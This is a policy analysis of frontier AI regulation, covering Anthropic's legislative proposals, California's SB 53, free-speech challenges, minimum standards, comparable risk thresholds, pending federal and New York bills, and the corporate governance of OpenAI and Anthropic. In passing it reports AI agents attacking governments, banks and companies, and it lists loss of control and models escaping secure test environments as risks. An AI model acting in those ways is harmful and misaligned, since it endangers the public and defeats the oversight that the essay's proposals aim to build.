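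### Anthropic's move away from disclosure alone

Anthropic's position has changed more. In July 2025 it proposed little beyond disclosure. The largest developers would publish a framework and a system card for each model, and would certify their own compliance. Lying about compliance would be illegal, so existing whistleblower protections would also apply. That December, Anthropic published its compliance document for SB 53 and argued that the law stops companies from quietly abandoning their commitments when models become more capable or competition intensifies.

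By June 2026, Anthropic had concluded in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient". It had found that its Claude Mythos Preview model could discover thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system. The accompanying Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026) proposes new duties for developers that train models using more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

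The minimum contents of a safety framework are modest. The developer would have to:

- name the models it covers;
- describe how it evaluates four risks, namely biological weapons, cyber-attacks, loss of control and automated AI research, with the standards, tests and safeguards it uses;
- name the company officer responsible;
- describe how it changes the framework.

Each year the company would certify to a government agency that it had followed the framework, with penalties for material misrepresentation. It would publish a risk report at least every six months. Within six months of the law's enactment, it would have to engage an independent evaluator with access to the unredacted report and to its most capable models. The evaluator would publish a review of whether the company's information was adequate and its analysis rigorous, and say whether it disagreed with the company's risk estimate.

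The developer would still write the document. Under the four items, Alder could treat a model as dangerous only at 60 networks, or decide that staff may use it without safeguards. But outside evaluators would judge the remaining risk, whatever the developer promises in its framework, and one who thought Alder's model dangerous at 45 could say so publicly. Under one enforcement option Anthropic describes, a finding of significant catastrophic risk would allow the agency to seek fines or a ban on further releases, which goes further than Illinois's compliance audit.

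Anthropic then turned the framework into a draft bill and circulated it privately in Congress, and Politico published the draft on 16 October 2026. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises the draft, which would require developers to test models, publish safety plans and model reports, and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Evaluators would register with the department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours. The department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that a disaster was foreseeable and imminent. The disaster would have to kill or badly hurt more than 50 people or cause losses above $1 billion, and it would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber-attack or a model's escape from control.

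Critics mostly compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before the House, and found it weaker. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, evaluators could certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Anthropic's own June framework had suggested exploring licences for evaluators and left a possible role for agency rules, but the draft drops both ideas. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding audit at the lowest price. That seems likely, because the developer would choose the evaluator and could pay it. Bullock also called the draft "pretty reasonable" in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, and said it was more than other frontier labs had done,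 though weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

The draft would also displace state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. If Congress enacted it as written, only Congress could later strengthen those duties. Anthropic has told lawmakers that the draft's wording on state law was "not precise enough" and that it will rewrite that wording, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

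Six weeks later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went beyond both texts. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that he outlined legislation that would let the government block unsafe models and require companies to meet safety thresholds before developing their models further. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he also wants states to be free to exceed federal requirements and companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply. Thresholds set by law would be minimum standards, so on that point the company that argued most fully for developer-written documents in 2025 no longer thinks such documents are enough.

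### Objections to any mandated document

Some people think that even a bare duty to write and publish goes too far. Their simplest objection is the burden on developers. The direct expense is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, particularly one that already publishes a framework. The indirect burden could be larger. OpenAI and Anthropic each keep a separate compliance document, and the staff who can write it are often the same people who run the tests. Lawyers may also cut candid passages for fear of a lawsuit. Still, the duty has support from some people who generally favour limited regulation. One of them, Dean Ball, a policy analyst who now works at OpenAI, included a developer's "safety and security framework" in a draft statute.

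The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider make a broader argument in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and the book *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). They studied laws that make businesses and professionals inform ordinary people facing complicated choices, such as whether to take out a mortgage or consent to medical treatment. These laws work only if legislators choose the right information, businesses present it clearly, and recipients read it, understand it and use it well. They found that these steps regularly fail. People receive far more disclosures than they could read, and each new one competes with the rest for their attention. Legislators keep passing these laws because they cost the public budget little and provoke little opposition, and a disclosure law can then be passed instead of a rule that would have protected people.

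A safety framework can be useful even though few customers will read it, because its readers are regulators, researchers, journalists and rival companies, who have the training to understand it and often a professional reason to read it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's point that disclosure mandates can displace other regulation is harder to answer, because legislators who have required twelve companies to describe their safeguards may well feel that they have dealt with the subject.

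History also gives some support to the case for disclosure. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, compare California's law on AI training data to an ingredient label, and recall how food, drug and car companies resisted disclosure laws that later made products safer. But in one of their main examples, the response to thalidomide, Congress also set a minimum standard by requiring manufacturers to prove that a drug was safe and effective before selling it, so labelling alone does not explain the improvement. Whitmer and Rashkovich also note that researchers discovered child sexual abuse material in a widely used set of training images. The researchers did so by inspecting the data itself, and a published summary would probably not have revealed the material.

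### Compelled speech

Free speech is the objection most likely to bring down a statute, because American courts can strike down laws that force companies to speak. Courts generally apply strict scrutiny to a law that dictates what someone must say, which means the state must show that the law is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. Few laws pass this test. Commercial speech gets less protection. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell, as long as the rule is reasonably related to a proper state interest and does not unduly burden the business.

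The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied these rules to a disclosure law in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how they moderated them. The trial judge treated the reports as commercial disclosure and let the law stand for the time being. The appeals court reasoned instead that the reports went beyond the terms of a product and made companies express views on contested political questions. It therefore applied strict scrutiny and found that the law would probably fail. The court suggested that California might have asked companies whether they moderated certain categories without making them define those categories. The state later settled and agreed not to enforce that part of the law.

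xAI is now using the First Amendment against Assembly Bill 2013, which makes developers publish a summary of their training data under twelve headings, including the sources, the size and whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. In the extracts printed by the legal blog that published *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), Bernal reasons that the summaries help people to decide whether to use xAI's model or a competitor's, and so fall under the rules for commercial speech. Bernal also found xAI's claim that the law would expose trade secrets too general. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* stresses that this was only a refusal of emergency relief, and did not settle whether the law is constitutional.

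xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. The judges appeared sceptical of the company and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports.

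A win for California would not automatically protect safety frameworks. Bernal's reasoning depends on customers using the information, which Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt and xAI has disputed. The policy case for safety frameworks relies on expert readers instead. A state defending a framework requirement in court might therefore have to emphasise customers, even though it mainly has officials and researchers in mind.

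The free-speech risk also varies with the degree of prescription. Prescribed text is the most exposed, especially if the state makes a company publish a contested opinion in its own name, such as that its models threaten human survival. Required topics are safer when they cover facts, such as which tests a company ran, than when they cover its views on a disputed danger. The same applies to a common form, where the number of networks breached is a fact but the probability of a catastrophe is an opinion. Minimum standards are probably the least exposed if the legislature writes them as rules of conduct, because an order to disconnect a dangerous model from the internet doesn't make anyone say anything. The free-speech objection may therefore push a cautious legislature away from dictating documents and towards regulating behaviour, which few of the people who raise it would welcome.

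### A company that promises little

If Alder publishes its threshold of 60 networks, states that staff may use a dangerous model without safeguards, and then does what it wrote, it has complied with California's law. Critics such as Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), stress that the law holds companies only to their own commitments.

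Supporters can answer that Alder's weak promise is now public. Business customers can ask about it, reporters can compare it with a rival's threshold of 20, and Alder can't later lower its standards without publishing a reason. Some companies would care about this, but one with loyal customers and little concern for its reputation might not. Anthropic's June proposal gives a stronger answer, because an independent evaluator could tell the public that the remaining risk was too high even if Alder had kept its promise. This depends on the evaluator being competent and free to disagree, so the self-certification in the leaked draft matters.

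The remaining answer is that a weak framework is itself evidence. If Alder publishes a poor threshold, legislators learn that they need a better one and can enact it. The strength of this answer depends on how much harm occurs before legislators learn this. Smaller cyber-attacks may well come before a disastrous one, and regulators can learn from them, but the first serious failure involving an engineered pathogen could itself be the disaster. Bommasani and colleagues accept that some harms from AI could be irreversible, and for those harms it makes little sense to wait for evidence from a weak framework.

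California has quickly moved on from its first law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. On 18 November, Governor Newsom, whose veto had helped to start the lighter approach, released recommendations that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that he convened the expert panel behind them after AI agents had attacked governments, banks and private companies. Those attacks probably did more than any published framework to change his position, although confidential incident reports, which outsiders cannot see, may also have played a part. Legislators can introduce new bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December.

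## The case for government minimum standards and a common form

People who want laws that go further than California's are asking for two separate things, a minimum standard for what developers promise and a common form for presenting those promises. Campaigners and members of Congress have mostly pursued minimum standards, while researchers who study developers' governance documents have done more to make the case for a common form.

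### What California's law leaves to the company

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) makes the fullest argument for a minimum standard, beginning with the charge that Senate Bill 53 holds companies only to their own commitments. ARI's 2025 critique pointed out that a developer could lawfully write, in effect, that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it thinks them unimportant. If the developer then found a serious danger in a model already on sale, the law would require it to reduce that danger only as far as its framework promised.

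The critique also points out that no one routinely checks whether companies keep their promises, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the Attorney General. It adds that no official can act quickly in an emergency and that the law is hard to update. The last problem matters less in California, where the legislature passes hundreds of bills a year, than it would in a federal statute that Congress might take years to amend. ARI presented New York's RAISE Act as a better model because the version the legislature first passed required reasonable safeguards and barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The amended act has no such standard.

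ARI's other main argument is that the federal government already controls releases without written rules. In June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time, which ARI describes as a de facto licensing scheme. This argument ought to appeal to developers too, since they can prepare for a published standard but not for an official's private judgement. It also weakens the case for letting companies decide the content, because without a written minimum they may face an unwritten one.

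However, ARI goes too far in claiming that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. The American state laws don't, but the EU's AI Act sets broad minimum standards for managing systemic risk.

### ARI's minimum standard, step by step

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes a federal law that would cover any developer that has started to train a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Because the second test counts spending rather than revenue, the law would include a well-funded company that has nothing on sale yet. The duties would also apply to models that only a developer's own staff use.

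Each developer would publish a framework that addresses five risk domains:

1. chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats;
2. the ability to carry out cyber-attacks;
3. automated AI research and development;
4. harmful manipulation, including large influence operations, especially those that foreign states direct;
5. autonomy, which includes loss of control and misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

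The regulator could add a domain but not remove one, because the statute itself would list these five.

For each domain, the developer would have to explain how it tests for the risk and why those tests are sufficient. It would state the thresholds of model behaviour or test results at which it must respond, and when it would notify the federal authorities. It would also state the conditions for stopping development or release, and name an officer responsible for the framework. The developer would file the framework with the regulator, which would publish all the frameworks in one catalogue.

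So far these are only required topics, though they are more specific than California's. Alder, the imaginary developer, could cover all of them and keep its threshold of 60 breached networks. The regulator would set the minimum standard by deciding what counts as adequate, and would revise that decision on a fixed cycle. It would draw on developers' published commitments, independent research, its own examiners' findings and technical analysis from CAISI. ARI doesn't suggest any figures.

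Companies would contribute evidence but would not vote on the standards, and the regulator could require more than most of them already do. If one developer showed that a stronger safeguard worked, the regulator could require it of everyone in the next cycle. That would reward a company that is ahead on safety, because its rivals would have to catch up. But a company that mainly wants to keep its costs down would have a reason not to disclose the safeguards it could adopt.

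The minimum could become stricter from one cycle to the next, but not looser. ARI wants this rule because developers can now revise their own commitments at will, and a minimum that officials could loosen under pressure would have the same weakness. The rule protects the public's margin of safety rather than any particular number. If the regulator had set the threshold at 30 breached networks, it could tighten the figure to 20, but could relax it to 40 only if better safeguards had made a model that breaches 40 networks at least as safe as one that breached 30 had been. Nobody can yet measure such a margin with much confidence, so a cautious regulator would probably leave an outdated figure in place.

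Government examiners would then check whether the developer does what its framework promises (a compliance check) and whether the framework meets the federal minimum (an adequacy check). Alder could pass the compliance check, as it could pass Illinois's audit, and still fail the adequacy check if the federal minimum were 30 networks.

ARI separates the checks because it would let private firms take over much of the compliance work but none of the judgement about adequacy, which it regards as a matter of public policy. At first the government would do all the work, since no healthy market in independent evaluators exists. Federal teams would test models, and a standing team would examine each developer's practices, as Federal Reserve supervisors do at the largest banks. Once an official certified that a given domain had enough qualified firms, each developer would face one examination by the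 government and another by a firm of its choice. Eventually the government could assign a second private firm in place of most of its own examiners, but it would always do some examinations itself.

ARI proposes emergency orders for dangers that the standards fail to anticipate. A senior official in an office named in the statute could order a developer to halt training, internal use or release, to add particular safeguards, or to withdraw a model from the market. The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. It would then stay in force while the court quickly considered the case, but only for a fixed period. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to uphold it. Anthropic's draft bill, by contrast, would require a judge's agreement before the government could stop a model, which could delay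 the response to a fast-moving cyber-attack by days.

ARI expects the government to use these orders rarely, because each framework would already contain conditions for stopping. A less prominent provision, which would require a developer to pause until it and the regulator settled any dispute over whether a safeguard was adequate, might matter more in practice. The developer would bear any losses from the delay, so the regulator would have considerable leverage without declaring an emergency.

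The blueprint also limits federal power. Stronger state laws would stay in force, compliance would not protect a company from lawsuits, and the scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

ARI asks for a common form in only one area, the automation of AI research. Developers would file quarterly figures, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous research and the share of the AI's output that people had checked. They would also file within four business days of any material change. ARI bases this on the reports that American public companies file for investors. It proposes no such template for the safety framework, so two frameworks could both meet the federal minimum but be difficult to compare.

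### Thresholds in different words

Suppose that Alder and an equally imaginary rival, Birch, each publish a threshold for biological weapons.

> **Alder:** We treat a model as dangerous when it gives an untrained person meaningful help in making a known pathogen.

> **Birch:** We treat a model as dangerous when it substantially raises the chance that a trained biologist could cause mass casualties.

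Readers cannot tell which company is more cautious. Alder's threshold appears low, but "meaningful" could cover anything from saving someone an hour to supplying a step they could never have worked out. Birch's appears high because it mentions mass casualties, yet a trained biologist may need very little help to cause them. Neither company gives its baseline, which might be a person with a textbook, a search engine or last year's model. Even if both tested the same model honestly, Alder could call it dangerous while Birch released it.

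A common form would fix the missing details. Imagine a standard laboratory exercise that volunteers attempt with and without the model, where those without it can still search the internet. Each company reports how many percentage points the model must add to the volunteers' success rate before the company treats it as dangerous:

| Volunteers | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| No laboratory training | 10 points | 30 points |
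| Degree in biology | 30 points | 15 points |

Alder is stricter about untrained people and Birch about trained ones, which readers could not have known from the companies' sentences. Putting the figures in a table does not make them adequate. A minimum standard that capped both rows at 20 points would force each company to change one figure. The cap would be meaningful only if both companies used the shared exercise, so a numerical minimum requires a common unit of measurement, though not a common document layout.

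Real frameworks also contain ambiguous thresholds. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, used the phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" for weapons risks. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, points out that reasonable observers could differ on what this meant, and quotes a better test from British government guidance, under which several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed a threshold.

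*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a memo from Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with established risk management standards. The standards include ISO 31000, which applies to any organisation, as well as its counterpart for AI and a standard for medical devices. An organisation that follows such standards decides how to measure the likelihood and severity of harm, sets the level of risk it will accept, and compares its findings with that level. The companies mostly go straight from what a model can do to the safeguards that follow. They rarely explain why they set a threshold where they did, or how likely and severe the harm would be at that point.

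This makes comparison difficult even within a single framework. A reader can't tell whether a company's fourth level for biological and similar weapons represents as much danger as its fourth level for automated research. The number of levels also varies between companies. For example, Amazon had one threshold for each risk, while OpenAI had two.

For contrast, Ziosi and colleagues cite aviation, which limits failures that would prevent a safe landing to fewer than one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years for a single aircraft in constant flight. Manufacturers and regulators can work with that number, but it is based on decades of engineering data and accident records. Nobody has comparable records for pandemics that began with an AI model's help, so an equally exact figure for AI would be mostly guesswork. A common form could still require each company to publish its estimate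 and its reasoning, so outsiders could at least see where the companies disagree.

The memo recommends new standards for frontier AI rather than simply applying the existing ones. Ziosi and colleagues found the existing standards abstract, unsuited to general-purpose models and, in some respects, behind the companies' own practices. For instance, general risk standards rarely provide for testing by outsiders or for the early indicators that Microsoft uses to decide when a model needs deeper tests. The new standards would keep these practices and add the missing link to likelihood and severity.

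### A shared list of warning signs

Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes a more specific remedy called "FSPs Plus". FSP stands for frontier safety policy, another name for a safety framework. Developers would use a standard list of "precursory capabilities" instead of inventing their own thresholds. Precursory capabilities are the smaller skills that a model must have before it can do something dangerous.

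To take an invented example, a model that attacks a company's network unaided might need to find a weakness, then write code that exploits it, then move from one machine to the next, and finally keep track of its plan through hundreds of steps. A standards body would define each skill, and experts would agree on a test for it. Each developer would choose the skill at which its safeguards begin. If one developer, Birch, chose the second skill and another, Alder, chose the fourth, a reader could see that Birch would act sooner. The list would also give earlier warning than a threshold such as "a complete attack", because the component skills appear first.

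The list is a common form because it fixes the vocabulary and lets each company choose where on it to act. A legislature could make it a minimum standard by requiring safeguards no later than, say, the third skill.

In the second part of FSPs Plus, developers would commit to writing safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. If a model had one of the listed skills and the company could not make a convincing case, the company would pause. Pistillo acknowledges that no frontier company had published a safety case by early 2025, and that existing ones were closer to best guesses than to the arguments used in aviation or nuclear power.

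Pistillo also responds to the objection that experts may never agree on the list, or may agree too late. ISO, the international standards body, usually takes about three years to produce a standard, and it might be quicker just to define phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance". Pistillo suggests starting with the skills experts do agree on and having developers settle a first version through the Frontier Model Forum. A computing industry consortium set a precedent by developing a measure of servers' energy efficiency that later went into an international standard.

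The objection about speed is stronger now than when Pistillo wrote. Less than two years later, OpenAI's Astra reached the highest cyber level in the company's framework, while an ISO committee that had started work at the time of Pistillo's writing would still have more than a year to go. This makes the quicker industry route more attractive, although that route lets the companies write the first draft.

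Under an early draft of the EU's code of practice, signatories would have defined their risk tiers "on a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories" where possible. The final code lets each signatory define its own tiers.

### What pending bills would prescribe

Congress has not enacted a minimum standard or a common form. On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that members had no clear consensus on a final bill's core ideas or on whether federal rules should displace state ones. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but President Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry and could veto a bill. Law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for mandatory risk frameworks but calls the timing uncertain.

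The most developed federal text began as the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), companies with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish a safety framework and hire licensed auditors every six months to check compliance with it. Fines could have reached $1 million per violation per day. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that CAISI's guidelines would have stayed voluntary. In exchange, the draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build models. ARI and the main American trade union federation opposed this provision.

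The sponsors then divided the draft by subject. The House Science Committee approved most of the pieces in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The sponsors introduced the safety provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July.

The FRONTIER Act comes nearer to a minimum standard than any state law. The bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) defines a term for "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, says it would hold developers and their verifiers to one public standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, without writing a single testing method into law. Competing private organisations would do the checking under government licences, which the government could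 revoke if a verifier's work was unreliable. The bill differs from ARI's blueprint mainly in who judges adequacy, since ARI would never delegate that decision.

The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Fathom wants the government to have milder tools for making companies close gaps before a catastrophe is near. This criticism is fair, because a minimum standard is most useful well before an emergency, when a regulator can still tell a company to rewrite a weak threshold.

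Trahan is now rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The new version would add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help to build their successors. It would also leave stronger state laws in force, according to an outline of 19 November described in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text was still unpublished at the end of November. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so Trahan will have to reintroduce this one in January unless it passes within weeks.

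In negotiations in September, senators were debating a different approach, a "duty of care", according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable. A duty of care is the loosest form of minimum standard. It would adapt easily to new technology, but a company might not learn exactly what the duty required until an official or a judge had decided a case.

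The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presents six principles that Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, set out in October. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that houses CAISI, would write standards for AI systems capable of catastrophic harm, and independent auditors would confirm that a developer met the federal safeguards before it released a model. MeriTalk lists the risks as cyber-attacks, chemical and biological threats, loss of human control, and agents that escape from secure test environments. The framework is an outline, not a bill, but Cantwell could chair the committee in the new Congress.

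New York may act sooner. In late October, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced the "RAISE Act 2.0", which would cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years. According to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), state-licensed examiners would evaluate developers' safety practices and risk assessments. DIGIT, the state's new AI office, could limit the computing power a developer uses for training and automated research if necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop dangerous activities.

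Developers would also report every quarter on how much of their AI research is automated, but these reports would be hard to compare unless the state defined how to measure automation. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* adds that a senior officer would have to certify filings and that fines would accrue daily, so a repeat violation could cost $90 million over 30 days. The bill has not passed, and the legislature's two-year session runs only through 2026, so the sponsors will need to reintroduce it.

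### Do regulators know enough?

Any minimum standard requires officials to judge work that they understand less well than the companies do. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that the comparable reports and outside audits in OpenAI's blueprint rely on test methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist. A government standard would need the same methods and assessors. Funding is also short. The Great American AI Act draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, a fifth of the revenue of the smallest company it covered.

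Supporters can answer that each developer sees only its own test results, while a regulator's examiners who visited all of them could see which safeguards had held and which had failed. ARI also wants dedicated funding, and suggests using the special hiring and pay rules of the national laboratories to attract experts.

The regulator would need several cycles to build up that knowledge. In the first, it would depend heavily on the companies, so the first minimum would probably be close to what the better ones already do. Even that modest minimum would be useful, because it would catch a company like Alder that promises far less than its rivals.

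### Would the largest companies write the standard?

If officials depend on companies for evidence, the companies can shape the standard. A developer might present an effective safeguard as impractical, or promote a test that its own models pass. ARI's protections include a regulator-run fund through which developers pay their examiners, a cap on how much an evaluator can earn from one developer, rotation of examination teams, and restrictions on staff moving between examiners and developers. These protect the examinations better than the writing of the standard, for which ARI relies on the regulator's independent judgement and on research from outside the industry.

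The common form is more exposed to industry influence in one respect. Pistillo's quickest way to produce a list is to start with the Frontier Model Forum, whose members have a commercial interest in leaving out skills that their next models are about to acquire. Governments and academics would join at the formal stage, but they would be working from the Forum's draft, and it is usually easier to amend a draft than to replace it.

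Small companies would have less to fear, because ARI's blueprint covers only developers that spend at least $100 million a year on training. But a newcomer that reached that threshold would immediately have to meet a standard based on what its larger rivals had shown to be feasible.

### One mistake in every document

When twelve developers write their own frameworks, an error in one may not appear in the others. But if they all use the same test, they all miss any danger it fails to detect. The 100 standard networks in the Alder example might contain no hospital equipment, and every developer could then release a model that is unusually good at attacking hospitals. A shared list of warning signs could fail in the same way if a model reached a dangerous ability by a path not on the list.

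The risk is greater for a common form than for a minimum standard. A minimum leaves companies free to do more, and in ARI's blueprint developers would still choose their own tests and defend them. Examiners would also have to report any imminent risk of severe harm that neither the standard nor the company's framework covered. A common test has no such built-in protection, because outsiders can compare results only if everyone takes the same test.

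Regulators could reduce the problem by requiring each developer to report results from the common test and from at least one test of its own design. Outsiders would use the common test to compare companies and the companies' own tests to look for dangers it had missed. But the companies' own tests would be as hard to compare as today's thresholds, and the same small teams of specialists would have to run both kinds.

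## Whether the state should prescribe a developer's charter

Even a strict rule on thresholds leaves open who decides whether a model has crossed one. The company's charter determines that, and it can also let another body overrule management. Executives write the safety framework and can rewrite it. If Alder, the imaginary developer, lowered its threshold to 30 breached networks and investors complained about lost sales, management could go back to 60 and publish a reason. Changing a charter normally takes a vote of the shareholders as well as the board, so a safety term in the charter is protected from a chief executive acting alone, but not from shareholders who want to remove it.

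### The public benefit corporation

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, a type of for-profit company that Delaware and many other American states recognise. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors and can remove or sue them, so directors have strong reasons to put profit first. A public benefit corporation names a benefit to society in its charter, and its directors must balance that benefit against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people its conduct materially affects.

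In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Twitter to illustrate how a public benefit corporation differs from an ordinary one. Elon Musk offered so much for Twitter that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed the public's interest in who ran the site.

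Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, point out that neither Delaware's public benefit corporation statute nor the state's case law specifies how directors should balance shareholders' financial interests against other interests when they conflict. A board that discusses a model's dangers and then releases it anyway can therefore say that it balanced the interests.

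Only shareholders can sue over how a public benefit corporation's directors balance profit against other interests. Delaware requires those suing to own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic, which the stock market valued at about $2 trillion in November 2026, $2 million is a millionth of the company. A few shareholders who cared about safety could easily own that much together, but they would have to persuade a judge that informed directors had weighed the interests unlawfully. Members of the public cannot sue, because under the statute directors owe them no duty on account of the public benefit. The company must report to shareholders on its public benefit every two years, but need not publish the report.

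A company can also give up benefit corporation status. xAI began in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation and dropped the designation the following year, while its founder, Elon Musk, was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission.

### OpenAI's agreement with two states

OpenAI started in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit and later set up a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control. In December 2024 it proposed to turn that arm into a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would hold a large stake but no control. Fried and Reiter trace the plan partly to SoftBank, which had made new funding conditional on the removal of a cap on profits. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, objected to the loss of control. OpenAI kept the nonprofit in charge, renamed it the OpenAI Foundation, and accepted conditions in return for the two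 states' agreement not to oppose the restructuring.

The agreement signed by the California Attorney General (2025) and the list in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) contain these main terms:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore profit.
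- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company but can attend all of its board meetings.
- The company publishes a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.
- The Foundation gives California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or the loss of its power to appoint directors.

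The rule on safety decisions goes well beyond ordinary public benefit law, because it removes the balancing that makes the public benefit form so hard to enforce. The committee's power also fills a gap in the safety framework by letting the committee stop a model even if a threshold turns out to be too high.

Critics of the restructuring disagreed about what the states had won. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions and called the result a substantial improvement on the first plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", since it had never imposed its values on the business. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that OpenAI did not answer a reporter's questions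 about how it would keep the Foundation independent.

Weissman's complaint has some merit because the two boards overlap. When the deal closed, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were mostly supervising themselves. The states required that, within a year, at least two directors serve only on the Foundation's board, but two would still be a small minority. The Foundation can also give up the special shares that give it control. California would receive notice, and it reserved its legal rights, but the agreement gives it no explicit veto.

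The states could bargain over these terms only because OpenAI began as a charity. Delaware's attorney general acts for a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. No attorney general has that role at Google, Meta or Anthropic, so the states could not have obtained the same conditions there without new legislation. Even OpenAI's terms may not last. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports Jesse Fried's prediction that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to change the agreement if its structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price.

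### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic designed its own structure. In 2023 it gave a special class of share to a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, serve one-year terms and choose their successors. The share carries no right to profits but allows the trust to elect directors, starting with one and rising to a majority. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that customers and suppliers can bargain with a company over price and terms, but the general public cannot charge it for the risks it imposes on them. The public benefit form lets directors consider the public's interests without making them accountable to the public, so Anthropic created a shareholder whose job is to care about the public.

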